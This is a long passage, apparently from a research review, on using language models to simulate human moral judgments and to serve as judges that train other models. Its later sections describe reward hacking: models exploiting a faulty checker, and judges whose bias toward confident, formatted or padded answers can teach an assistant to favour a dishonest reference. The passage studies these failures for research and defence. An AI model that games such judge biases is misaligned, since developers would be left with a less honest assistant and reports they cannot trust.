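A result that shows no problems is less informative, because models can miss small changes in wording. Some rated "shave him" almost as harshly as "shame him", so their ratings could not have helped a researcher catch a misprint or predict whether participants would notice a one-word difference between two conditions. A few human readers are better for these checks.

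Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider models adequate for a first guess at the direction of an effect, but advise against using them to decide how many participants to recruit. In the Lithuanian survey, people with better attitudes to change were more engaged and reported better performance, and 36 of the 37 models reproduced the direction of this relationship.

Simulated answers vary less than human answers, so a sample size calculated from them can be too small. Suppose the true difference between two conditions is 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 100 people per condition. If a model gets the difference in points right but has only 55% of the human standard deviation, the difference will look like 0.73 standard deviations, and the same calculation will give 30 people per condition. A study of that size would detect the real effect only about a third of the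 time.

### Estimating means

A researcher estimating people's average rating of a scenario can reduce random instability in a model's answers by averaging over several wordings, but this won't remove a bias that all the wordings share. A model may be good enough to sort familiar acts from worst to best, for example to choose a varied set of scenarios. Using it to choose two acts that people consider equally bad is riskier, because it can give the same score to acts that people would rate differently.

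An average verdict also does not show which answer is most common. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to divert the trolley in a trolley problem with three options. In an earlier study, 34% of the students made that choice, 27% chose to push the man and 39% chose to do nothing.

### Estimating effects

An experiment estimates the difference between two conditions, so researchers should use the same wordings in both. Any wording effect that is the same in both conditions then cancels out, but wording can still change the difference itself. Suppose the difference averages 10 percentage points, about the size of the human context effects that Sauter and Schirmer measured in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, and the choice of wording typically shifts it by 10 points in either direction. A single wording could easily give a difference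 of 0 or 20. Averaging over 25 wordings reduces the typical error to 2 points.

That gives a precise estimate of the effect on the model, which may differ from the effect on people. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Hewitt and colleagues' predictions were accurate about which effects were larger, but Cummins notes that they tended to be too large and needed adjusting downwards.
- Park and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the eight Many Labs 2 results they could analyse. In one, about whether a cheap gift can seem more generous than a costlier one, the effect was 9.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.78 in people.
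- Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight studies on four models and found that agreement with people varied from one experiment to another.

Newer models do not always match human moral preferences more closely. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* measured how features such as age or the number of people at risk affected whom a model would spare in a crash. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with human preferences, the best GPT-4 version scored 0.6, and the later GPT-4o and o1 models mostly scored 0.9 to 1.0.

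An effect simulated with a language model can help a researcher decide which experiments to run. It can't yet replace an experiment whose conclusion depends on the size of the effect, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain when the scenario is new.

### Testing theories

A psychological theory usually makes claims about why people judge as they do, so several measures have to be related in the right way. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested this with a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales.

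The models broadly reproduced people's ranking of the doctor's character in the four versions. Like people, they rated the doctor more highly, and as acting more from duty, when the doctor reported the fraud. But in the smaller group, reporting the fraud did not change people's ratings of how much the doctor wanted to help others, whereas it raised the models' ratings by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People's ratings of the doctor's desire to harm a colleague also rose by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings changed by between −0.38 and +0.49.

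People who saw the doctor as hostile thought less of the doctor's character, but this relationship was weaker in four of the five models. The relationship was modest even among people, and the models' ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, which can weaken it further. Rescaling the ratings would not remove the main disagreement, though, because the models and the people differed on which motives the act suggested.

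Models' answers can also show relationships that people's answers don't. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined seven chains in which one attitude might affect another through a third. None had shown a detectable indirect effect in the human data, but four showed a statistically significant one in the models' combined answers. Adding more simulated respondents would make such a false result look more certain.

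Theory testing therefore requires the most stability, but stability alone doesn't make a model suitable for it. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* warns against treating a model's agreement with people as an explanation. A researcher who used Wu and Dreher's models to test whether people both admire and distrust whistleblowers would have found the admiration but little of the distrust. Adding more prompt variants would have made that result more precise without correcting it.

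## Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

Collecting more simulated answers doesn't correct a model's errors. Testing the model on other questions first doesn't rule out errors either, because a model that reproduces people's behaviour on some tasks may not do so on related ones, as *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) points out.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to what is being studied. If a model makes religious people sound slightly stricter than they are and everyone else slightly more lenient, most individual answers will be nearly right, but the difference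 between the groups will be too large.

A researcher can instead ask a small number of people the question, measure the model's average error in simulating their answers, and subtract that error from the average of the large simulated sample.

### The prediction-powered estimate

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out this method for any predictions that are easy to produce but possibly wrong. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a country's adults think it is permissible for a father to read his daughter's messages because he is worried about her. She has profiles of 10,000 randomly chosen adults, with age, education, religion and so on, and uses a model to simulate each person's answer. The simulated answer is "permissible" for 62% of them.

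She also draws 200 other adults at random from the same population and asks them the question. The model answers from their profiles too. Of these 200 people, 52% say "permissible", but the model says it for 60% of them, so it is 8 points too high on average. The estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃_i*) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*X_j*) − *Y_j*] = 0.62 − (0.60 − 0.52) = 0.54

The first sum runs over the *N* = 10,000 people who have only a simulated answer, and the second over the *n* = 200 who also gave a real one. *Y* is a person's real answer, and *f*(*X*) is the answer the model simulates from that person's profile.

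Reordering the sum as 0.52 + (0.62 − 0.60) shows what the model contributes. The 200 people's own answers give 52%. The model predicts 60% for these people and 62% for the whole population, which suggests that the sample includes slightly too many strict people by chance, so the estimate rises by 2 points. The model's predictions can be too high or too low overall and still be useful, provided they roughly reflect who is more permissive than whom.

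A bias that shifts the model's average equally in both groups therefore cancels out. If a different wording raised the model's figures to 72% and 70%, the estimate would still be 54%. The researcher doesn't need to know that the bias exists or what caused it.

But she has to use the same prompt and the same model for both groups, and preferably run them together. GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to Himmelreich's trolley question fell by 16 points in nine days. If the same drop happened between the run for the 200 and the run for the 10,000, the estimate would be 16 points too low.

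Most experiments in moral psychology estimate a difference between two conditions, and the researcher can correct each condition separately. If the simulated difference is 20 points overall, and among the people who also answered the simulated difference is 19 points and the real one is 8, then the simulation overstates the difference by 11 points in that group, and the corrected overall difference is 9 points.

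### When the correction improves on the human sample

The human sample was already unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. The only reason to add the model is to make the estimate more precise, and a poor model makes it less so. The variance of the corrected estimate is

σ²_(*f*−*Y*) / *n* + σ²_*f* / *N*

where σ²_(*f*−*Y*) is the variance of the model's errors and σ²_*f* is the variance of its answers. With many simulated answers, the second term almost vanishes. The human sample alone has variance σ²_*Y* / *n*, so the correction helps only if the model's errors vary less than people's answers do.

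If the model's answers and people's answers have the same variance σ² and a correlation of *r*, the errors have variance 2σ²(1 − *r*), which is smaller than σ² only when *r* is above 0.5. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 means that the model matches the person's answer about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) warn in *PPI++* that inaccurate predictions can make the original method worse than using the human data alone.

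The remedy is to give the model less weight:

human mean + λ × (model's mean on the large sample − model's mean on the shared sample)

Setting the weight λ to 0 leaves the model's answers out of the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the simple version. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that with a suitable weight it is never less precise than an estimate from the human sample alone.

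With many simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is (σ²_*Y* − 2λ*r*σ_*Y*σ_*f* + λ²σ²_*f*) / *n*. It is smallest when λ = *r*σ_*Y* / σ_*f*, and then equals (1 − *r*²) times the variance of the estimate from the human sample alone. If *r* is 0.5 in the example, the best weight λ is about 0.5 and the estimate becomes 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.53. In practice, the researcher estimates the weight from the human sample, which adds little error if the sample is large.

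The table shows how many people it would take to match the precision of 200 people plus a very large simulated sample:

| Correlation between model and person | Simple version | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 208 |
| 0.4 | 167 | 238 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

Because the gain depends on the square of the correlation, a correlation that sounds respectable can be worth very little.

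### Which correlation counts

The researcher in the example has one scenario and a sample of people, so her gain depends on the correlation between each person's answer and the model's prediction for that person. The correlation of 0.95 that Dillion and colleagues found is between average ratings across different scenarios, so it doesn't show that she would gain much. A model that predicted the same answer for everyone in a given scenario could match those averages perfectly and still be useless to her. Its mean prediction would be the same on the large sample and the shared one, so the corrected estimate would always equal the human mean.

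A model's correlation with people's average ratings matters when a researcher samples scenarios instead of people. Suppose she wants the average wrongness of 5,000 everyday acts, but can pay people to rate only 100 of them, chosen at random. If the model rated all 5,000 and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's averages, combining the two sets of ratings would give an estimate about as precise as having people rate nearly 900 acts. But moral psychologists more often ask what people think of a particular act.

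Correlations across individuals are usually much lower. Cummins compared the simulated and real scores of 85 people under about 240 combinations of model, prompt and settings. The correlation never rose above 0.40 for belief in a just world or 0.22 for the question about racial attitudes. Even with a correlation of 0.40, adding simulated answers would make a sample of 100 people only as precise as a sample of 119, and that figure is optimistic because it uses the best result from all the combinations tested.

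Giving the model more information about each person may help on some tasks. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, analysed "digital twins" of 2,058 people, which a model simulated from each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The correlation between twin and person was 0.86 for which groceries they would buy at a given price, but only about 0.39 for a classic error in reasoning about probability. They also cite a study of digital twins in which the individual correlation was 0.20. Researchers therefore can't assume that twins will predict people's answers to a new moral dilemma as well as they predicted grocery choices.

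Instability in the model lowers the correlation further, but averaging its answers over prompt variants recovers most of the loss. Suppose half of the variation in the model's answers comes from wording and random draws, and that the correlation would be 0.40 without them. With one answer per profile, the correlation is 0.28, and 100 people give as much precision as 109 would alone. Averaging ten independently varied answers per profile raises the correlation to 0.38 and the equivalent sample to 117. Averaging also makes simulated people too alike to replace a human sample, but that does no harm here because the spread is estimated from real people's answers.

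### A benchmark across two surveys

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested whether models' simulated answers contain any information about individuals beyond what their demographics reveal. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey, including ones on abortion and the death penalty. Another 16, including one on whether avoiding a fare can be justifiable, came from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They gave two Claude models and two Llama models the profiles of about 100 respondents per question.

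The comparison was a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people with a similar profile. Chen and colleagues built it from other respondents' data:

| | US survey | World survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% correct | 38.8% correct |
| Models, one answer per profile | 50–59% | 17–25% |

Asking the models for a probability for each option let the best of them match the table in the US survey, but they remained at least 11 points behind it in the world survey. In the US survey, the same request also produced overall distributions of answers very close to the real ones, so a researcher who checked only those distributions would have thought the simulation a success.

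These figures are a reason for caution, but they don't measure how much a correction would help. If a model answered one point too high for everyone on a ten-point scale, it would almost never give a person's exact answer, yet its answers could correlate almost perfectly with the real ones, and the correction would remove the error. The models also did worse when Chen and colleagues measured how far the predictions were from the real answers, but a constant shift would increase those distances too.

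The formula works with predictions from any source, so a researcher should try a lookup table or a simple regression in place of the language model. Survey statisticians have long used this kind of adjustment. The language model's advantage is that it can answer a question nobody has asked before, whereas a lookup table needs earlier human answers to the same question.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models greatly exaggerated the differences between groups, a problem that a single correction for the whole population may not fix. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one, and often more.

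Subtracting one average error gives a sound estimate for the population but leaves nearly all of this exaggeration in the figures for each group. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which such a correction increased the error for women by 58.5% and reduced it for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7%. Reporting on women separately requires a human sample with enough women to estimate the error among them.

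The answers also depended on the order of the options. Reversing the order changed 9.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions in the US survey and 10.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, compared with noise floors of 1.1% and 2.6%. In a smaller check on the world survey, it changed 14.3% of Sonnet's predictions and 22.6% of Haiku's.

### Fixing the configuration in advance

A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the population, the items and the quantity to estimate, and fix the model version, the prompt or variant pool, the settings and the treatment of refusals.
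2. Draw people at random from that population and give them the exact items.
3. Run the model on both sets of profiles with the same configuration.
4. Calculate the corrected estimate and its confidence interval, and report them beside the estimate from the people alone.
5. Repeat the calculation for every other defensible configuration and publish all the results.

The first step matters because the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires the predictions to be independent of the human answers. A researcher who tries many prompts on her 200 people and keeps the one with the smallest errors has partly fitted the prompt to those people. The model will look more accurate than it is, and the confidence interval will be too narrow.

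Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, used housing prices to demonstrate the problem with training a predictor and drawing conclusions from the same data. According to Tigre and Souto, this kind of reuse cut the share of intervals that contained the true value from 90% to 47%.

Cummins shows that a configuration chosen on a small sample can fail badly. He split the 85 people into two halves and used the first to choose the configuration that best reproduced the correlation between their two questionnaire scores. In that half, the chosen configuration produced a correlation of 0.169, close to the 0.165 found in people. In the second half, it produced −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. The same procedure worked much better with 500 election survey respondents, where the chosen configuration's match with the human pattern was 0.877 in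 the first half and 0.804 in the second.

A researcher who wants to choose a prompt this way should therefore use one group of people to choose it and another to estimate the correction. This leaves fewer answers for each step. For training a predictor, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a method that uses every person's answers for both the training and the correction. It usually divides the people into several groups and predicts each group's answers with a model trained on the others. The method consistently gave more precise results than setting aside part of the sample for training.

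The fourth step compares the corrected figure with the human sample alone to show whether the model added anything. In an earlier version of their work, Tigre and Souto used a correction in which the term meant to repair the model's errors cancelled out exactly. They report that it often appeared successful anyway, because the improvement came from the human answers. The method had looked good because the corrected figure was compared with the raw simulation.

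For the fifth step, Cummins recommends a specification curve, a chart of the result under every plausible configuration. He also advises researchers to register the list before they look at the outcome. His own uncorrected correlations ran from −0.40 to 0.78, but a correction should bring the results much closer together. Three configurations for the question about the father might give:

| Configuration | 10,000 simulated answers | Simulated answers for the 200 | Corrected estimate |
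|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 60% | 54% |
| B | 35% | 34% | 53% |
| C | 81% | 82% | 51% |

The simulated figures differ by 46 points and the corrected ones by 3. If the corrected estimates still differed by far more than sampling error could explain, the likely cause would be a fault in the procedure, such as a prompt that changed between the two groups.

### Mixing, trusting or abandoning

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, used the weighted estimate to plan studies. They treat people as the gold standard and the model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". Their method calculates the effective sample size, the number of people who would give the same precision without the model, and finds the cheapest mix of real and simulated answers for the precision the researcher needs.

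Hullman and colleagues report a test of this correction on moral dilemmas. Adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. By the formula for a mean, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. At that correlation, even an unlimited supply of simulated decisions would raise the effective sample size only to about 11,400.

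The mixed subjects design always produces an estimate, because a useless model simply gets a weight near zero. Tigre and Souto's scheme, which they designed for consumer research, can also tell the researcher to stop. It separates two faults, simulating the wrong people and giving the wrong answers for the right people, and applies three tests in order of cost:

- Do the simulated profiles overlap enough with the real population?
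- Do different models rank the groups in the same order? If any two models' rankings have a correlation below 0.5, the researcher abandons the simulation.
- Within each group, how much do real answers rise when simulated answers rise by one point? A slope between 0.5 and 1.5 counts as acceptable.

The first two tests need no new human answers, so they can rule out a simulation but never justify trusting one.

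The third test is less decisive than it looks. With many simulated answers, its slope equals the best weight λ. Tigre and Souto tell a company to abandon the simulation for older rural women because the slope is 0.48, whereas the mixed subjects design would give the model about half weight and keep whatever information it has. A slope near 1 doesn't justify trusting the model either. A model that puts every answer 20 points too high has a slope of exactly 1, so the researcher also has to compare the averages. Tigre and Souto call their thresholds operational defaults and apply them inconsistently. Elsewhere in the paper, they choose "correct" rather than "abandon" for slopes of 0.21 to 0.28.

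Their scheme is more useful for a problem with the human sample itself. Suppose half the population thinks the father may read the messages, and these people are one and a half times as likely to answer the survey. Then 60% of respondents will say "permissible", and the correction will pull the simulated answers towards 60%. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of a missing answer depends on the answer itself, every method they tried gave biased results, including using the human data alone.

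Tigre and Souto therefore allow a correction only if the researcher has a record of everyone she invited, including those who didn't reply. She can then give more weight to respondents whose profiles resemble those of people who seldom replied. In their simulations, this worked when the profiles accounted for who replied, although in some cases the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. When whether people replied depended on the answer they would have given, the intervals almost never contained the true value. They tested the same failure on real ratings of political parties by hiding some of the answers, and the estimates were off by more than 5 points on a 100-point scale.

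### Why not ask only people

Hullman and colleagues object that by the time a researcher has enough human answers to measure the model's error reliably, she may have enough to answer her question without the model. Cummins likewise asks why she wouldn't put the effort into collecting more human data.

At the correlations found so far, the objection is usually right. Suppose a study needs the precision of a 1,000-person sample, each person costs $3, and each simulated answer costs one cent. With a correlation of 0.35 and ten extra simulated answers per person, the researcher needs 887 people. She saves $339 on participants and spends $98 on the model, which leaves $241, or 8% of the budget, for designing and checking the simulation. With a correlation of 0.86, like that of the grocery twins, she would need only about 330 people, so the objection would fail.

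Better models could raise the correlation only to a limit, because people don't always give the same answer twice. If two answers from the same person, a week apart, have a correlation of 0.7, no prediction can have a correlation above √0.7, or about 0.84, with a single answer. Even with an ideal model, a sample of 200 people would then be only about as informative as a sample of 670 without one.

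The case for a correction is strongest when each human answer is expensive and a small gain in precision matters. Hullman and colleagues give health interventions as an example. The case is weaker than it might seem for people who are hard to reach, such as a small religious community whose views on end-of-life care a hospital wants to know. Cummins expects models to be even less reliable for such groups, and the hospital would still have to recruit enough members to find out how wrong the model was.

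## Using a model to judge other models' conduct

An assistant trained on a model judge's verdicts learns from the judge's errors. The company training it can't correct for this afterward, whereas a researcher who simulates survey answers can measure the model's average error and subtract it from the results. The harm an unstable judge does therefore depends on which of its errors an assistant can learn.

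### From two answers to an updated model

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to write a reference for an employee who was often late. Training on a judge's verdicts takes four steps:

1. The assistant writes two answers. One praises the employee's real strengths, and the other claims a perfect attendance record.
2. The judge reads the request, both answers and a written principle, such as "choose the more honest answer". It gives each answer a probability of being the better one, say 70% and 30%.
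3. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any single answer a score.
4. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The third step usually relies on this formula, where *r* is an answer's score:

*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B))

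A preference of 70% corresponds to a gap of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 between the two scores.

The first developers to use this method took some precautions against unstable judges. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) drew one written principle at random for each comparison, as Bai and colleagues had. It suggested that averaging over all the principles might produce better data, but did not try this because of the computation required. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had their judge compare every pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two results. If the honest reference gets 90% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the reward model learns from a preference of 70%.

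An assistant that Lee and colleagues trained this way did about as well as one trained on human preferences. People preferred its summaries to those of an assistant with neither kind of training 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the assistant trained on human preferences. Lee and colleagues also had the judge score each answer directly from 1 to 10, without a reward model. This avoids a problem with the third step, where the reward model learns from the assistant's early answers and becomes less accurate as the assistant changes.

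An overconfident judge can also distort training. When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on those probabilities learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

### Random flips and exploitable errors

Suppose an accurate judge would prefer the honest reference 70% of the time, but random errors flip 15% of the judgments. The observed preference is then 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64%. If a share *p* of judgments flip at random, a true preference *q* becomes *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*. The honest reference still ranks first, but the gap between the scores, in log-odds, shrinks from 0.85 to 0.58. The two would tie only if half of the judgments flipped.

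Experiments confirm that training can work despite a good deal of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs and reversed some of the test results that served as its reward. When they reversed the results for all the answers to a problem at once, error rates of up to 20% lowered the final score by less than 1 point out of 100, and 30% lowered it by 2. The true losses could be a few points larger, because the study included only a few runs at each rate. At 40%, performance fell substantially. Reward models seem similarly robust to random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), on a standard test where guessing would score 50%, a reward model scored 80% after training with a quarter of its labels randomised, and 76% with half randomised.

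Random errors aren't always harmless. Plesner and colleagues found larger losses when they reversed the results of individual answers, which is closer to how a judge errs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions a Llama model whose training collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed.

However, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which an arithmetic checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". A model trained with an accurate checker got 85.6% of the problems right, while a model trained with the faulty one got 0.6% right. The model did not exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time.

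In moral judging, the equivalent of "python" could be a confident tone. Suppose the judge adds 1.5 to the score of any confident answer, and only the dishonest reference sounds confident. The honest reference's lead of 0.85 becomes a deficit of 0.65, so the judge now prefers it only 34% of the time. Collecting a hundred times as many judgments from the same judge would only give a more precise estimate of that 34%. The assistant would also learn to sound confident in every other answer, since that raises the score whatever the content.

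*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about human raters whose state at the time of rating pushes their judgments in one direction. The reward model learns to reward whatever cues they favoured, and more data doesn't reliably prevent this. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. This understates human bias, since people share many biases. But the distinction between noise and bias explains why a company shouldn't be reassured that its model judge reverses its verdicts less often than its human raters do, because the model can still be more biased.

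### How a judge's errors spread

Some consistent errors also do little damage. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model memorised that answer for that question, but almost nothing carried over to new questions.

A judge's tendency to reject a whole type of answer did carry over to the trained model. On twelve of the 750 training questions, the Llama model correctly named the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Empire, and one strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. The model was then tested on former-state capitals that it had known before training and that weren't in the training questions. It said "I don't know" to 98% of them. It hadn't forgotten them, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't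 know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or in the overall rate of "I don't know". To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only the twelve by hand. The model refused 31% of the unseen former-state capitals when none of the twelve were rejected, and 85% when four were.

Training also turned a judge's tendencies into something close to rules. One judge rejected 84% of the correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with this judge refused 89% of the time on former states and only 5% of the time on present-day states. Rewarding long answers also led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested this.

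The experiment used factual questions, and nobody has repeated it with moral ones. If the result carries over, a wrong verdict on one unusual dilemma will do little harm, but a judge that slightly undervalues answers recommending reporting wrongdoing could teach an assistant to discourage reporting in general. Cheung and colleagues found a bias of this type, a lean towards inaction, in four models.

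### A model that judged its own arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their small Gemma 4 model on its own judgments, using a method designed to guard against order flips. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that the character in each could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model argued each dilemma from an assigned moral theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, and wrote eight competing arguments each time.

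The same model then judged all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, which took 56 judgments. If it preferred a different argument when the order changed, the researchers scored the pair as a tie. From the wins, losses and ties they calculated a strength for each argument, subtracted a penalty if it was longer than the others, and trained the model to write more like the strongest ones. They then tested it on other material:

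| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips with the order of options, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Preference flips with order when judging people's arguments | 29.9% | 38.5% |

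The model had become more decisive without becoming a better judge of moral questions. It used "must" and "should" much more often and conceded less to the other side. The reward favoured such words more than any other feature the researchers measured. Counting a comparison as a tie when the verdict changes with the order of the arguments can't prevent this, because an argument sounds just as firm in either position.

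De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the model also became easier to lead because a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach one, and the easiest premise to base it on is the one the user has supplied.

The length penalty was also less effective than it looked. It removed the judge's preference for longer arguments within each group of eight, but the average answer still grew from 780 words to 1,078. A penalty for being longer than the rest of the group can't stop all eight answers from getting longer together. The researchers attribute the growth to the new style and the training method, and don't think the model was deliberately padding its answers.

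The last row of the table matters to anyone choosing a judge. Training halved the model's order flips when it gave verdicts on dilemmas, but increased them when it compared arguments that people had written. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, its accuracy stayed at about 82%, but the share of pairs it left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. A developer therefore has to test a model on the judging task itself, because its stability as an adviser may not carry over.

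Consistency was also easy to improve. Adding four well-chosen examples to the untrained model's prompt cut order flips on the ambiguous dilemmas to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

The study covers one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. Two variants of the training had the same result, with fewer flips but no better judgment. But no version used a larger, separate judge, which might have rewarded better arguments.

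### Reliable judges with biased verdicts

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest study of model judges so far, also found that a consistent judge can be a poor one. It covers about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, including the leading ones of April 2026. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, meaning that it almost always repeated its verdict when it saw the same comparison again. It also had the strongest position bias, at 0.192 on a scale where 0 means that both positions win equally often and 0.5 means that one always wins. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of only 0.004.

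On MT-Bench, a set of human-labelled comparisons, the judges matched the human preference 79 to 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance can't explain all of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. The percentages leave out the pairs that people had called ties, and the kappa figures presumably include them. If so, the judges were much worse at recognising a tie than at picking a winner, which is a serious weakness in a judge of moral dilemmas.

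Judges' preferences about style are often stronger than their position bias, and easier for an assistant to exploit, because it controls how it writes but not whether its answer comes first. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. The score was the share of comparisons that the formatted answer won minus the share it lost. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while position bias was at most 0.04. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, compared with 73 to 97% for four of the five judges.

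The two studies seem to disagree about whether length affects a judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and its success, and advise testers to worry about it less. Soumik found that Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models clearly preferred answers padded with filler, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. The results probably differ because Norman and colleagues compared ordinary answers, which differ in many ways besides length, while Soumik compared padded and unpadded answers with the same substance. Soumik's comparison is the better test for a developer who plans to train on the verdicts, because an assistant can learn to pad any answer.

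Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Toward robust LLM-based judges*) measured this kind of vulnerability. They took pairs of answers in which the better one was known, rewrote the worse answer to add a feature such as an assertive tone, and removed that feature from the better one. They then counted how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong. Depending on the judge, an assertive tone reversed 5.9% to 68.4% of correct choices, and length reversed 11.2% to 73.8%.

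Accuracy was a poor guide to how stable a reward model's choices were. Two reward models chose correctly about 83% of the time on the original pairs. Added features reversed 11.4% of one model's correct choices and 23.3% of the other's, averaged over the applicable biases. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer the more stable one.

### What each remedy repairs

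Each of the common remedies works against some errors and has no effect on others:

| Remedy | Reduces | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Judging in both orders and averaging | Position bias | Preferences about tone, length and format |
| Scoring order flips as ties | False winners in close cases | Errors that are the same in both orders |
| Several judge models | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors the models share |
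| Written criteria | Vague or hidden standards | Biased use of the criteria |
| Human checks on split cases | Errors in cases where the judge wavers | Errors the judge makes consistently |

If a judge compares two answers in both orders and its verdict flips, averaging the two probabilities keeps information that scoring a tie discards. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and 45% when it comes second. The average is 70%, so A is probably better.

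Soumik found that scoring flips as ties lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on 200 comparisons designed to have one clearly better answer, because many of the discarded verdicts had been correct. This scoring changed the judges' preference for formatting by no more than 0.06.

Treating a judge's flips as ties is more useful when the flips fall on close cases. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested a larger Gemma 4 on pairs of arguments that people had rated. It flipped on 16.6% of the pairs that people rated about equally and 2.6% of those where people strongly preferred one argument, so its ties would mostly mark close cases. The small model flipped on 35.1% and 22.7%, so treating its flips as ties would also discard many easy cases.

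A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and Kohli's nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes. Yue and Vance tried a majority vote of five judges on the former-state capitals. The two models trained on that vote still refused to answer for 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known, because the judges were uncertain about the same capitals. A panel of models from different companies can still reveal cases where the judges disagree, but their agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

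Scoring each written criterion separately lets a developer see what is driving the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) added a penalty for flattery to such a reward. After training, the models' assessments of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it, though some of the effect remained.

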